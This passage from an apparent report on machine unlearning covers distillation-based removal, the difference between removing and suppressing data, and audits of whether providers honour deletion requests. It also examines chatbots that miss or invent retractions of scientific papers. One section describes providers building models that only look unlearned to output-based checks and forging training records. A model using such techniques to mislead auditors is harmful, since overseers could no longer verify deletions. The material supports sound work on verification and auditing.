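The setting α determines how much of the old model is kept, and β determines the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6, each old weight shrinks to 40 percent of its value. A higher α makes the removal more durable, but the repair then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. If that ratio held for a model like Grok 4, which cost an estimated $490 million to train, one round would cost roughly $290 million to $390 million.

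Developers already distill large models into smaller ones to save running costs, so unlearning just before that step would add little cost. The method also spares them from labeling all their training data, since labeling 0.01 percent of it was enough. That helps greatly in removing a skill, which no one can trace to particular documents, but it helps less with a withdrawal. The new model learns by imitating the old one on unlabeled training text, which still includes the withdrawn documents unless the developer finds and removes them. Lee and colleagues tested the method on languages, arithmetic and hazardous knowledge, so it is unclear how well it would work for twenty of the two hundred invented authors.

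### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues argue that research on unlearning mixes up two goals, removal and suppression. Removal means the data has no influence on the weights, which in practice requires retraining or exact unlearning. Suppression means the model or the system around it is less likely to produce certain content. By these definitions, nearly every method tested on TOFU, including gradient ascent, is suppression, because these methods start from weights that the data has shaped and guarantee nothing about what remains.

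Removal has the opposite weakness, because a model can reconstruct content from what it retains. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its training data included people's holiday photos from Disney parks, and it can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse. Similarly, a model retrained without one person's records might still infer that person's health if a user supplies their address and age and the model has learned from similar people. A developer could remove more data to prevent this, but would then lose material that nobody asked it to delete.

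Ren and colleagues use "removal" and "suppression" differently, classifying methods by what their designers intended. Gradient ascent and NPO count as removal because they are meant to reverse training, while RMU, refusals and prompt-based methods count as suppression. But they conclude from the evidence on partial questions and further training that the removal methods mostly suppress too. They think suppression is often good enough for a commercial product, provided the model does not reproduce the material in normal use. As of mid-2025, they knew of no commercial product that claimed to use unlearning.

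The TOFU results support their conclusion more than their categories. No forgotten answers came back in the models produced with RMU, which they class as suppression, but 80 percent came back in those produced with gradient difference, which they class as removal. The designers' intention is therefore a poor guide to what a particular model still contains. Bogen and colleagues' stricter definition avoids this problem because it requires a guarantee. But it puts a model that resists every known attack in the same category as one that fails when a question is shortened, even though the difference matters a great deal to the person concerned.

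TOFU can test only half of Bogen and colleagues' argument. It shows clearly that suppressing answers is no substitute for removing data, but it provides little evidence about reconstruction, because nothing in the remaining data mentions the forgotten authors. For real people, TOFU's standard of success could even be harmful. A perfectly unlearned model would behave like the retain model, which answers questions about authors it wasn't trained on with fluent, invented details of the kind Arve Hjalmar Holmen complained about.

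## A provider that only pretends to have unlearned

Researchers who test unlearning on invented authors run the methods themselves and want to know the true result, but a company that has received a removal request may have other interests. Retraining is expensive and unlearning can make a model worse, so the easiest response is to change nothing and report that the data is gone. If Marta Lindgren asks a provider to remove her club newsletter from its model and the provider says it has, an auditor has to find out whether this is true. In the Everalbum case, the FTC relied on the company's sworn statement. An auditor who wants more evidence than that needs access to the model or its history.

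### What each party can see

| Access | What it allows someone to examine | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Responses to any question, sometimes with their probabilities | Lindgren, or any other user |
| Internal representations | The numbers that each layer passes to the next | An auditor, if the provider cooperates |
| Weights | Everything above, and how the model reacts to further training | An auditor with a copy, or anyone if the model is open |
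| Full training record | The data, the order of the batches and the saved checkpoints | The provider, or an auditor who can compel disclosure |

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, warns that providers may publish only the test results that suit them, because a model can pass one check and fail another. A provider that used gradient difference, for example, could truthfully publish its excellent forgetting score on TOFU and leave out its very poor privacy score, so the auditor should choose the test.

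### Membership inference

A membership inference attack uses a model's answers to infer whether a particular text was in its training data. Models usually predict their training texts better than other texts, so the simplest version checks for an unusually low error. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced a stronger version, LiRA, which compares the model with others that the tester has trained, some with the text and some without.

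Carlini and colleagues argue that a useful test must find members while wrongly flagging at most about 0.1 percent of non-members. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this standard, and LiRA was ten times as powerful. The false positive rate matters when there are many requests. If a provider honestly removes 10,000 documents, a test with a 5 percent rate will wrongly flag about 500 of them, while a test with a 0.1 percent rate will flag about ten.

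LiRA is much less effective on language models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested it on models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, training the comparison models on more than 20 billion tokens. The attack could succeed, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the probability that a test gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing yields 0.5.

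Nobody outside the company can measure the test's false positive rate on a commercial model, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. A tester would have to train the same model many times without the text and count how often the test still flagged it. Some researchers instead use texts written after the model's training ended, but these differ from older texts in their dates and topics. Others compare a published text with unpublished drafts, which ignores how publication affects other pages. In Lindgren's case, the online directory copied her address from the newsletter, so the test could flag the newsletter even on a model trained without it.

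*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. A company could use such errors in court to discredit an auditor. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the expected share of errors among the records a test flags. This would help a regulator that tests thousands of records, but it would not tell Lindgren whether the result for her newsletter was an error.

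When the provider claims to have deleted something, a missed member is the more serious error, because a test that fails to recognize the newsletter gives the same result it would give if the newsletter had been removed. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) found that the membership tests common in unlearning research overestimate how well unlearning protects people. Those tests apply one general attack to every example, and attacks tailored to each example were much stronger on both image and language models.

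### Planted markers

Someone who prepares before the provider collects the data can avoid the problem of the unknown false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher add a random nine-digit number to each article. Suppose Lindgren's club had printed one in its newsletter. A tester could then compare the probability that the model gives to this number with the probabilities of all the other numbers the club might have drawn. If the model never trained on the number, every rank is equally likely, so

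false positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible numbers and k is the lowest place in the ranking that still counts as a detection. With a billion possible numbers, a place in the top 1,000 has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being a coincidence. The test works only if the model has learned the number and the tester can see its probabilities, which most chatbots do not show.

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020) adapts planted data to deletion requests. A small share of users, called privacy enthusiasts, alter some of the examples they contribute. They might set four pixels or words to fixed values and attach a label they choose. A model trained on these examples tends to give that label whenever the pattern appears. After asking for deletion, the users test whether the pattern still produces the chosen label. Testing more examples can make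 the result more certain.

A marker that still works is strong evidence that the provider has not removed the data, but one that has stopped working is weaker evidence of removal, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *SMS*. If the provider retrains without a user's data, both the marked and the genuine examples are gone. But approximate unlearning can make a model forget the marked examples much faster than the genuine ones, so the marker may stop working while the user's real data still affects the model.

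The team therefore proposes hiding a secret pattern inside the genuine examples and training the model on an extra task that links the two. The provider must help with this during the original training, and the team assumes it is honest at that stage even though it may later cheat on deletion. Neither method would help Lindgren, whose newsletter contained no marker when the provider collected it.

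### Answers that only look unlearned

A provider can also manipulate the evidence, because it controls the answers that all these tests examine. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built image classifiers that responded to withdrawn images as an unlearned model would, although their internal representations had not changed.

The experiments used three datasets: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which contain small photos in 10 and 100 categories, and FaceScrub, a collection of faces. The models were ResNets, a standard type of image recognition network. Some requests covered a whole category or one person's face, and others covered a tenth of the training images, drawn from every category. Three output-based checks then tested whether unlearning had taken place. One measured accuracy on the withdrawn images, one was LiRA, and the third, TAPE, compared the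 model's probabilities before and after.

The checks accepted the deceptive models in 97.0 percent of audits for whole categories and 97.7 percent for individual images. The rate was at least 94 percent for every combination of dataset and check. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR10, deception took one to nine seconds, while retraining took about 20 minutes and approximate unlearning took one and a half to four minutes.

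A better statistic would not solve the problem, because if an honest provider's model and a dishonest provider's model answer every question identically, any score calculated from those answers is the same for both. Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that the auditor's ability to tell the two models apart is limited by how much their answers differ. A provider can create the same difficulty without intending to deceive, if it describes the effect of an ordinary output filter as unlearning.

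### Comparing internal representations

Zhou and colleagues' own check, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), looks inside the model. The auditor runs the old and new versions on the withdrawn images and on an equal number of retained ones, and measures four changes for each image:

- which parts of the representation are most active;
- how far the representation as a whole has moved;
- whether the images with the most similar representations are still the same ones;
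- whether the image is still as close to others of its kind as is normal for that model.

Any update to a model shifts its representations somewhat, so RUV measures only how much more the representations of the withdrawn images changed than those of the retained ones. To see how large a difference could arise by chance, it shuffles the labels "withdrawn" and "retained" 1,000 times and repeats the comparison. It accepts the provider's claim if the second-largest of the four differences exceeds about 95 percent of the shuffled results, so at least two of the four measurements must support the claim.

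On average, RUV accepted 98.9 percent of genuine unlearning runs for whole categories and 94.9 percent for individual images. It rejected 99.5 percent of the deceptive models for categories and 99.8 percent for individual images. TruVRF, an earlier check that requires the weights, caught only 15.7 percent of the deceptive models for categories and 79.6 percent for individual images. TruVRF took 91 seconds per audit, while RUV took about four.

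An auditor using RUV needs both versions of the model, the withdrawn data and some of the retained data, but not the weights or the training record. The models have to run in software that records their internal representations, and the auditor has to trust those recordings. RUV does not check which model the public is using, so a provider could unlearn the data properly in one copy, submit that copy for the audit and keep the old model in service.

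Partial removal is harder to catch than outright deception. When Zhou and colleagues retrained a model after removing only three quarters of the images in a request, RUV still accepted the result in 84 percent of audits for categories and 65 percent for individual images. When they removed only a quarter, the rates fell to 7 and 4 percent.

More fundamentally, Zhou and colleagues count it as correct when RUV accepts a model produced by approximate unlearning. The high accuracy therefore shows that RUV can detect whether someone has run an unlearning procedure, but not that the information is gone. RUV tests for a large change confined to the withdrawn data, so it might well accept a model like those on TOFU that still recognized the authors they were supposed to have forgotten. It does not accept every such change, though. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model further on the withdrawn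 images, which strengthened its knowledge of them, RUV correctly rejected 97 percent of the resulting models for categories and 93 percent for individual images.

A provider that knew about RUV could also try to train a model to pass it. Zhou and colleagues argue that the direct way to do this would be to produce a properly unlearned model first and then imitate its representations, so cheating would take more work than complying. Their argument covers only that strategy, and a provider might find an easier one. On TOFU, training models to score better on an inspection for hidden traces left more of the forgotten answers recoverable.

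Zhou and colleagues did not test any language models, though they name generative models as a next step. They tried RUV on a small vision transformer, which has the same basic design as most language models, and RUV reached 97.8 percent for categories and 93.3 percent for individual images. However, a classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories, while a language model can express the same fact in many ways.

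### The same weights from different data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that even an auditor with a complete copy of the weights could not prove that the provider had unlearned something. The paper compares training to building a Lego castle with blocks borrowed from friends. When one friend wants a block back, the builder could return an identical, unused block from someone else and leave the castle as it is, and nobody could tell from the castle whose block was still in it.

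The same can happen in training because each step averages the adjustments from a batch of texts. If two texts would change a weight by 0.2 and 0.6, the average change is 0.4. Two other texts that would change it by 0.3 and 0.5 have the same average, so either pair could have produced the resulting weight. A match across millions of weights is much harder to find, but Thudi and colleagues proved that if two datasets come from the same source, a close match becomes almost certain as the batches grow.

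They also show why a training record may not be enough. An auditor can check a record by repeating individual steps from the saved checkpoints, but has to tolerate small rounding differences. A dishonest provider could take its genuine record and replace every batch that contains the newsletter with another batch that leads to almost the same weights. The forged record would then describe a training run without the newsletter, which the provider never carried out.

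Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so a provider has to show that it followed a suitable algorithm and let outsiders examine how it did so. Their argument refutes any definition that accepts a model merely because its weights *could* have come from training on the retain set. Training without Lindgren's documents could conceivably produce a model that recites her address, but this would be extremely unlikely. The formal definition of exact unlearning avoids the problem because it compares how probable each model is under the two procedures.

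The practical threat from forged records looks smaller than it did in 2021. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the results of a training step vary when someone repeats it honestly. The errors from existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who tolerates only normal rounding noise would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that batches suitable for forging are extremely rare and consist of atypical data, which statistical tests could detect. These findings do not rule out a better forging method, and Suliman and colleagues only conjecture that a perfect forgery may be computationally infeasible.

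Forging also leaves the old weights in place. An auditor who had stored a digital fingerprint of the old model would see that the supposedly retrained model had the same weights, which real retraining would almost certainly have changed. A forged record would be more useful to a provider that denied ever having trained on the newsletter. To detect the forgery by repeating training steps, an auditor would need the full training record, which contains other people's data and the provider's trade secrets.

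### Proving the procedure without revealing the data

With cryptography, a provider could in principle prove that it followed the right procedure without disclosing the record. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, combine two tools for this. A commitment is a short code calculated from some data. It reveals nothing about the data, but its owner cannot change the data later without breaking the match. A zero-knowledge proof convinces others that a calculation was correct without showing them its contents. The method works as follows:

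1. The provider publishes commitments to the training data and to the model.
2. A person privately tells the provider which of their items to remove. The provider records this as a list of ones (keep) and zeros (remove) and publishes a commitment to the list, which the person checks and signs.
3. The provider retrains the model. The calculation multiplies each item's contribution by its one or zero, so removed items have no effect.
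4. The provider publishes a commitment to the new model, with a proof that it resulted from training on the committed data with the committed list.

Anyone can check the proof without learning the data, the weights, or even how many items the provider removed. After later requests, the provider has to combine the new list with the old list so that a 0 can never change back to a 1.

The method also makes forging harder because a verifiable random function, rather than the provider, selects the batches and produces evidence that nobody interfered. With 1,024 examples and batches of ten, a provider that chose freely could search about 3 × 10²³ combinations for a suitable substitute, but random selection leaves it with 103 batches in each pass through the data.

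Near-duplicates remain a problem because a text very similar to the newsletter would have almost the same effect on the weights. The provider can be required to prove whether any remaining item has such a similar effect. But removing those items could mean deleting someone else's data, and the team leaves that conflict unresolved.

The largest model in these experiments was a neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, or about 40 weights. Proving one training step on 50 examples took 0.94 seconds on an ordinary computer, after 8.9 seconds of preparation. The proof was 192 bytes and took 0.2 seconds to check. The proof's size and checking time do not grow with the number of training steps, but the proving time does. If the proving time also grew in proportion to the number of weights and the batch size, the same computer would need about 30,000 years to prove one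 step for a model with a billion weights and a batch of two million tokens.

Faster proof systems exist, but they are still far from being able to handle a frontier language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites one that takes about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an older image recognition network, and describes proving the full training of a language model as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation. The paper's own system only lets a provider prove a finished model's score on test texts, which the auditor chooses after the provider has committed to the model. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

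An auditor could use such a system to obtain the model's true error on Lindgren's newsletter, and the provider could not switch to another model after seeing the question. But interpreting that error would again be membership inference, with the same uncertainty about false positives and missed members. Neither kind of proof would show that the provider had deleted every copy of the old model.

*TrustErase*, a 2026 proposal, relies instead on an independent authority that does the initial training itself and later compares the provider's unlearned model with its own reference. For a model like Grok 4, the authority would need computing resources worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

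## Retracted studies in chatbot answers

Marta Lindgren cannot check whether a provider has removed her newsletter from its model, but corrections to published science are easier to check. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice telling readers not to rely on it, usually with reasons. It also marks the paper as retracted but normally leaves it online. Anyone can compare a chatbot's answer with that notice. The chatbot should warn the user about the retraction or answer from other evidence, but the provider does not have to remove the paper from its model.

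### Why a model learns the paper but not the retraction

In 2015 the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* published a paper on TIGIT, a protein that regulates the immune response. The journal retracted it in July 2024 because of falsified data. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) count 529 citations of the paper. Sixty came after the retraction, and the other 469 were published too early to mention it. Training data that ended in early 2024 could not include the retraction notice, and later training data may still repeat the finding hundreds of times for each mention of its withdrawal.

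*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) found about 12,200 of 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, an open collection of scientific articles for training language models. In a sample of 145, 79 percent had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. An AI model did the reading behind these figures, so they are less certain than a human count. In a separate sample of 397 retracted papers, 53 percent were cited a year or more after their retraction.

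Researchers post copies of their papers on preprint servers and personal pages, where nobody marks the copies when a paper is retracted. Publishers also use labels such as "correction", "erratum" and "expression of concern" inconsistently, as experts told MIT Technology Review in *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025). But famous retractions get news coverage on the web, so models have a better chance of learning about them.

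### Quality reports on 217 papers

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, therefore chose well-known cases. From about 56,700 retracted or questioned papers, they took the 250 that had received the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, and kept the 217 with usable abstracts. Journals had retracted or withdrawn most of these, and the others had corrections, official expressions of concern or serious criticism elsewhere.

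In September 2024 the team sent each title and abstract to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 30 times and asked it to grade the paper's research quality on the four-star scale of Britain's national research assessment. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. About 73 percent of the papers averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). Another 27 papers averaged below 2.5, but the reports on them gave ordinary reasons, such as weak methods or a lack of originality. Reports on five of these papers described the topic as controversial.

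The model's age explains little of this, because its training data ended in October 2023 and only eight of the 217 papers drew their first serious criticism after that.

Thelwall told Khedkar, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, that the team did not ask about retraction directly "because that's not what a user would do". The experiment therefore shows whether a warning appears unprompted in a task where it would matter a great deal, but not whether the information was in the weights. The model may have learned of a retraction without being able to connect it to an abstract, or it may have graded only the text in front of it. Two papers included by mistake, whose abstracts had been replaced by retraction notices, averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. Those scores fit both explanations, but a notice contains no research to grade, so a low score was likely anyway.

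The star ratings are harder to interpret than the missing warnings. A paper retracted because its authors published it twice may still be good research. The team also did not grade a matched set of sound papers, so retraction could have lowered the scores slightly without anyone noticing.

### Retracted does not always mean false

In a follow-up, Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true.

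| Answer about the claim | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True or probably true | 43.8% |
| Supported by research | 9.5% |
| Partly true | 13.0% |
| Debated or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established or not supported | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

About two-thirds of the answers were at least partly favorable, but this share doesn't measure the model's error rate, because a retraction withdraws only one piece of evidence and the claim may still be true. Plagiarism, duplicate publication and ethical violations need not affect a paper's findings. The team left out papers retracted solely for duplication or ethical violations, but could not establish whether most of the remaining claims were true, many of which were complex or very general.

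In 2018 the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a large trial of the Mediterranean diet because of faults in how the researchers had assigned participants to groups. At the same time, it published a new analysis with a similar main result, so a chatbot would be wrong to say that the retraction debunked the diet's benefits.

Of the retraction notices for the papers that Gracia matched to the training collection, 27 percent cited errors or unreliable results, 22 percent a paper mill (a business that sells fake papers) or manipulated peer review, 11 percent plagiarism and 10 percent duplicate publication. A notice can give several reasons.

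At least one of the 61 claims, that *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest known species of cheetah, was certainly false. The only fossil of this species was a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. GPT-4o mini was more careful about some health topics. It never endorsed five of the claims, three of which concerned COVID-19.

### Asking whether a paper has been retracted

A cautious user might ask a chatbot directly whether a paper has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested this by giving three open models, none of which could search the web, the titles and abstracts of 161 of the well-known papers, all retracted before October 2023. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 as retracted (18 percent), Google's Gemma 3 27B 25 (16 percent), and DeepSeek R1 70B 19 (12 percent).

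All three models identified the same 14 papers as retracted, whereas independent guessing at their rates would have produced an overlap of about 0.5 papers. Some knowledge of the retractions had therefore reached the weights. But when the models gave detailed reasons for a retraction, the details were usually wrong. When they denied that a paper had been retracted, they often explained that the supplied text did not mention a retraction, which suggests that they had only searched the abstract for a warning.

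Given the full text of articles from eight journals, the models wrongly reported a retraction in only 0.11 percent of the answers that Thelwall could score. Some of these wrong answers included an invented retraction notice, with a journal name and a list of supposedly plagiarized sources.

A test built around one notorious author produced far more false accusations. Joachim Boldt, a German anesthesiologist, was once a leading authority on giving fluids during surgery, and his studies helped shape clinical guidelines. By July 2023 he had 184 retractions, more than anyone else, according to Retraction Watch's *The new retraction record holder is a German anesthesiologist, with 184* (2023). Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, a list of 132 references and asked which had been retracted. The list contained:

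- Boldt's 50 most cited retracted papers;
- his 50 most cited papers that had not been retracted;
- 32 papers by other researchers called J. Boldt.

The results appeared in the *Journal of Clinical Anesthesia* in October 2025. Retraction Watch reports in *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* that the chatbots found, on average, fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18 percent of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5 percent of the other authors' papers. The average chatbot therefore found fewer than 25 retracted papers and wrongly flagged about ten sound ones.

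The higher rate for Boldt's own work suggests that the chatbots judged papers partly by their author's reputation. This may also explain why Thelwall found so few false accusations, since he had removed the authors' names from the full texts. Reputation is an unreliable way to judge a paper when its author has both retracted and valid work.

The answers also changed over time. In April the chatbots sorted the papers into retracted and not retracted. In July the team asked seven of the chatbots again, using the original question and a shorter one, and some replies now called a paper "worth double-checking" or likely to be retracted. Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. Hedging is more honest than a confident mistake, but the user still has to look up every paper. Developers may have updated the chatbots between the two rounds, so some of the changes may not be random.

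### Tools that search for sources

A chatbot with web search can find a retraction notice that its model never learned. In early 2025, Yao, Gu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 on 93 retracted stem cell papers (*AI misuse of retracted literature*, 2025). For each paper, they asked which study had reached that paper's conclusion. GPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about half of all its answers. Grok 3 based 69 answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction 32 times.

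DeepSeek-V3 used a retracted paper only once, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so a low number of retracted citations is not enough to show that a chatbot handles the literature well. The sample was also relatively easy. The team had found the papers by searching for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", so a tool that found the same record would also have retrieved the label.

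Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues compared nine free AI tools between June and September 2025 for *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, May 2026). They used the ten most cited retracted papers and the five most recently retracted ones. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. They asked everything twice. A tool was counted as handling a paper correctly only if all five answers were right.

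| Tool | Papers handled correctly, of 15 | Papers included in topic overviews without warning, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools at the bottom are marketed for scientific research. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that these tools rely on rarely updated databases but could not confirm this. The team separately analyzed OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, on some of the papers. It did well in topic overviews but poorly at identifying retracted papers.

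The scoring was strict in giving no credit to a tool that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning its retraction, but lenient in passing a tool on the overview questions if it failed to find the paper. With only 15 papers, small differences between tools mean little. Repeating a question also changed the rating of about 3 percent of ChatGPT 4's answers and 25 percent of Consensus's.

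All of these chatbots have since moved to newer models, so the scores only show how they performed in 2025. There is little newer evidence. In October 2026 McIntosh and Agrawal reported asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. When asked about TIGIT, it offered the retracted 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation" to use. Two questions are too few to show how often this happens, and McIntosh and Agrawal do not name the model or report whether it searched the web. Nobody appears to have published a large test of how the leading chatbots of late 2026 handle retracted papers when using web search.

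### Looking up every citation

A developer can reduce such mistakes without changing the model. Labenbacher and colleagues consider checks on a finished answer more realistic than removing retracted information from the weights. A check could work in three steps:

1. Software finds the DOI, a permanent identifier, of each paper that the draft answer cites.
2. It looks up each DOI in a database of retractions.
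3. If a paper has been retracted, the software removes it and requests a new answer, or adds a warning with a link to the notice.

Retraction Watch, a news site, launched its database of retractions in 2018 after finding that many were missing from the indexes researchers used. Crossref, a non-profit that registers DOIs, later acquired the database and made it public. A chatbot that checks the database can account for a new retraction as soon as it is listed, whatever the model learned in training.

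Retraction data can help research tools such as Consensus cite fewer retracted papers. In June 2025 MIT Technology Review asked several tools questions based on 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit five, all without a warning. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including Retraction Watch, and in August it cited only five. This was one small test, but outsiders could run it without the company's records.

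Some of the remaining failures come from gaps in the data. Retraction Watch's staff enter cases by hand, and its cofounder Ivan Oransky does not call the database comprehensive. In a forum thread, *Retracted articles* (2026), a user of the reference manager Zotero described a paper that the publisher had marked as retracted in Crossref on 1 December 2025. Zotero, which appears to use only the Retraction Watch data, still showed no warning about four months later. A tool should therefore check both the database and publishers' notices. Other services can flag nearly all the retractions already in the database. OpenAlex, a free research catalog, flagged 392 of the 397 in Gracia's sample.

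A tool can also find the retraction label and still fail to warn the user. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested several research tools on a famous retracted paper and an obscure one. Tay reports in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* that scite's assistant could retrieve a record marked as retracted and still summarize the paper without a warning. Ai2 ScholarQA warned about the famous paper but not the obscure one, probably because other articles discussed the famous paper's retraction. Tay recommends excluding retracted papers by default. If a user needs one, ordinary software should add the label to the citation so that the warning does not depend on the model.

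A model can use a label well if it receives one. Gracia showed five open models the original and corrected versions of passages from EU laws and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53 percent of the time, little better than chance. With dates and a label for the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99 percent of the time. However, the label has to be where the model will detect it. When Tay uploaded a PDF with "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages, neither OpenAI's o3 nor Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned this in its summary. A tool could avoid the problem by extracting the DOI from the file and looking it up.

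### Claims without a citation

A perfect lookup would stop a chatbot from citing a retracted paper as if it were sound, but it wouldn't catch an answer that repeats the paper's claim without citing anything. An answer such as "yes, green coffee extract reduces obesity" contains no DOI to look up. GPT-4o mini's answers about the 61 claims were mostly of this kind, since it was asked only whether a statement was true.

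The same gap appears in a proposed measure for AI research systems. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines a retraction-aware score:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, scores 0.95. Because retractions are rare, a system that cites widely may score about 0.998 on average, so the measure is informative mainly in fields where fraud is common. The denominator is at least 1, so an answer with no citations scores a perfect 1, even if every claim in it comes from a retracted paper. Developers who optimized for this score alone could raise it by making their systems cite less.

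A retracted claim can also reach the user through a paper that has not itself been retracted. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) examined about 10.5 million biomedical papers and found that some 219,000 of them, or 2.1 percent, cited at least one retracted paper. Journals later retracted only 683 of these. Many of the others may mention the retracted work in passing or criticize it, but some rely on its results. If a chatbot cites one of those, the lookup will not flag the citation. In Boldt's case, the chatbot might cite a review or an old clinical guideline that included his trials.

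Catching these cases requires checking the claim as well as the source. The software would have to search for current evidence on the question, check whether the supporting studies depend on retracted ones, and give the results to the model before it answers. Such a search should find the corrected analysis of the Mediterranean diet and that the cheetah fossil was forged. Whether the user then gets the right answer depends on whether the model follows the retrieved text when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

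## A fact or a user's wish that has changed: correcting the model through retrieval

Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022 and lost the title on 19 July 2026, when Spain beat them, according to PBS News' *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026). A model whose training data ends before that day has learned that Argentina are the champions. The data was correct when the developer collected it, and nobody wants any document removed. The developer only needs the model to answer "Spain" from now on, which a retrieval override can achieve without new training. Software that checks for retracted papers can look up an identifier in a public database. Most facts that expire have no such database, so retrieval software has to search for the current answer, and the model has to use it.

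### From the store to the answer

When a user asks who the world champions are, a retrieval override works in four steps, and each can fail:

1. Store: someone adds the result of the final to a database, a document collection or a web index. The override fails if nobody does this. It may also fail if an older entry, "Argentina are the world champions", stays in the store without a date.
2. Search: the software looks for entries that share words with the question or have a similar meaning. It may not run at all if the system treats the question as one the model can answer alone. It may also find only the old entry, which matches the question just as well as the new one.
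3. Insertion: the software puts the best matches into the prompt along with the question. The prompt may then contain both champions, or so many old articles that the new one is hard to pick out.
4. Answer: the model generates its reply from the prompt and its weights, and can still name Argentina.

If a fact changed after training, the weights cannot supply the right answer, so

P(correct answer) = s × u

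where s is the probability that the new fact reaches the prompt and u is the probability that the model uses it once it is there. A better search engine raises only s. To measure u, researchers skip the search and put the new fact directly into the prompt.

### Supplied text against memory

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, use the 2026 final as their example of an expired fact but ran their experiments with false statements. In a typical prompt, they told the model that the capital of Poland is London, then asked it for the capital of Poland. An answer of "London" meant the model had followed the supplied text, and "Warsaw" meant it had followed its memory. They built 47,299 such prompts about 218 countries, and smaller sets about five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or founded a company. They tested 31 open models with between 124 million and 32 billion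 weights.

Averaged over all models and kinds of fact, the memorized answer won 24 percent of the time. It won more often in larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory (1 would mean that reliance always rose with size). Part of this correlation is trivial, because a model cannot recall a fact it never learned. Even without a misleading statement, the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test. But the correlation was still 0.48 for capitals, which all but the smallest models had learned well.

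A topic's frequency had a less consistent effect. Of the 31 models, 17 answered from memory more often for countries that people write about a lot, but the largest, Qwen3-32B, did not. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on far more text may store even rarely mentioned countries firmly. Their measure of frequency, based on general word counts, may also differ from the frequencies in the models' training data.

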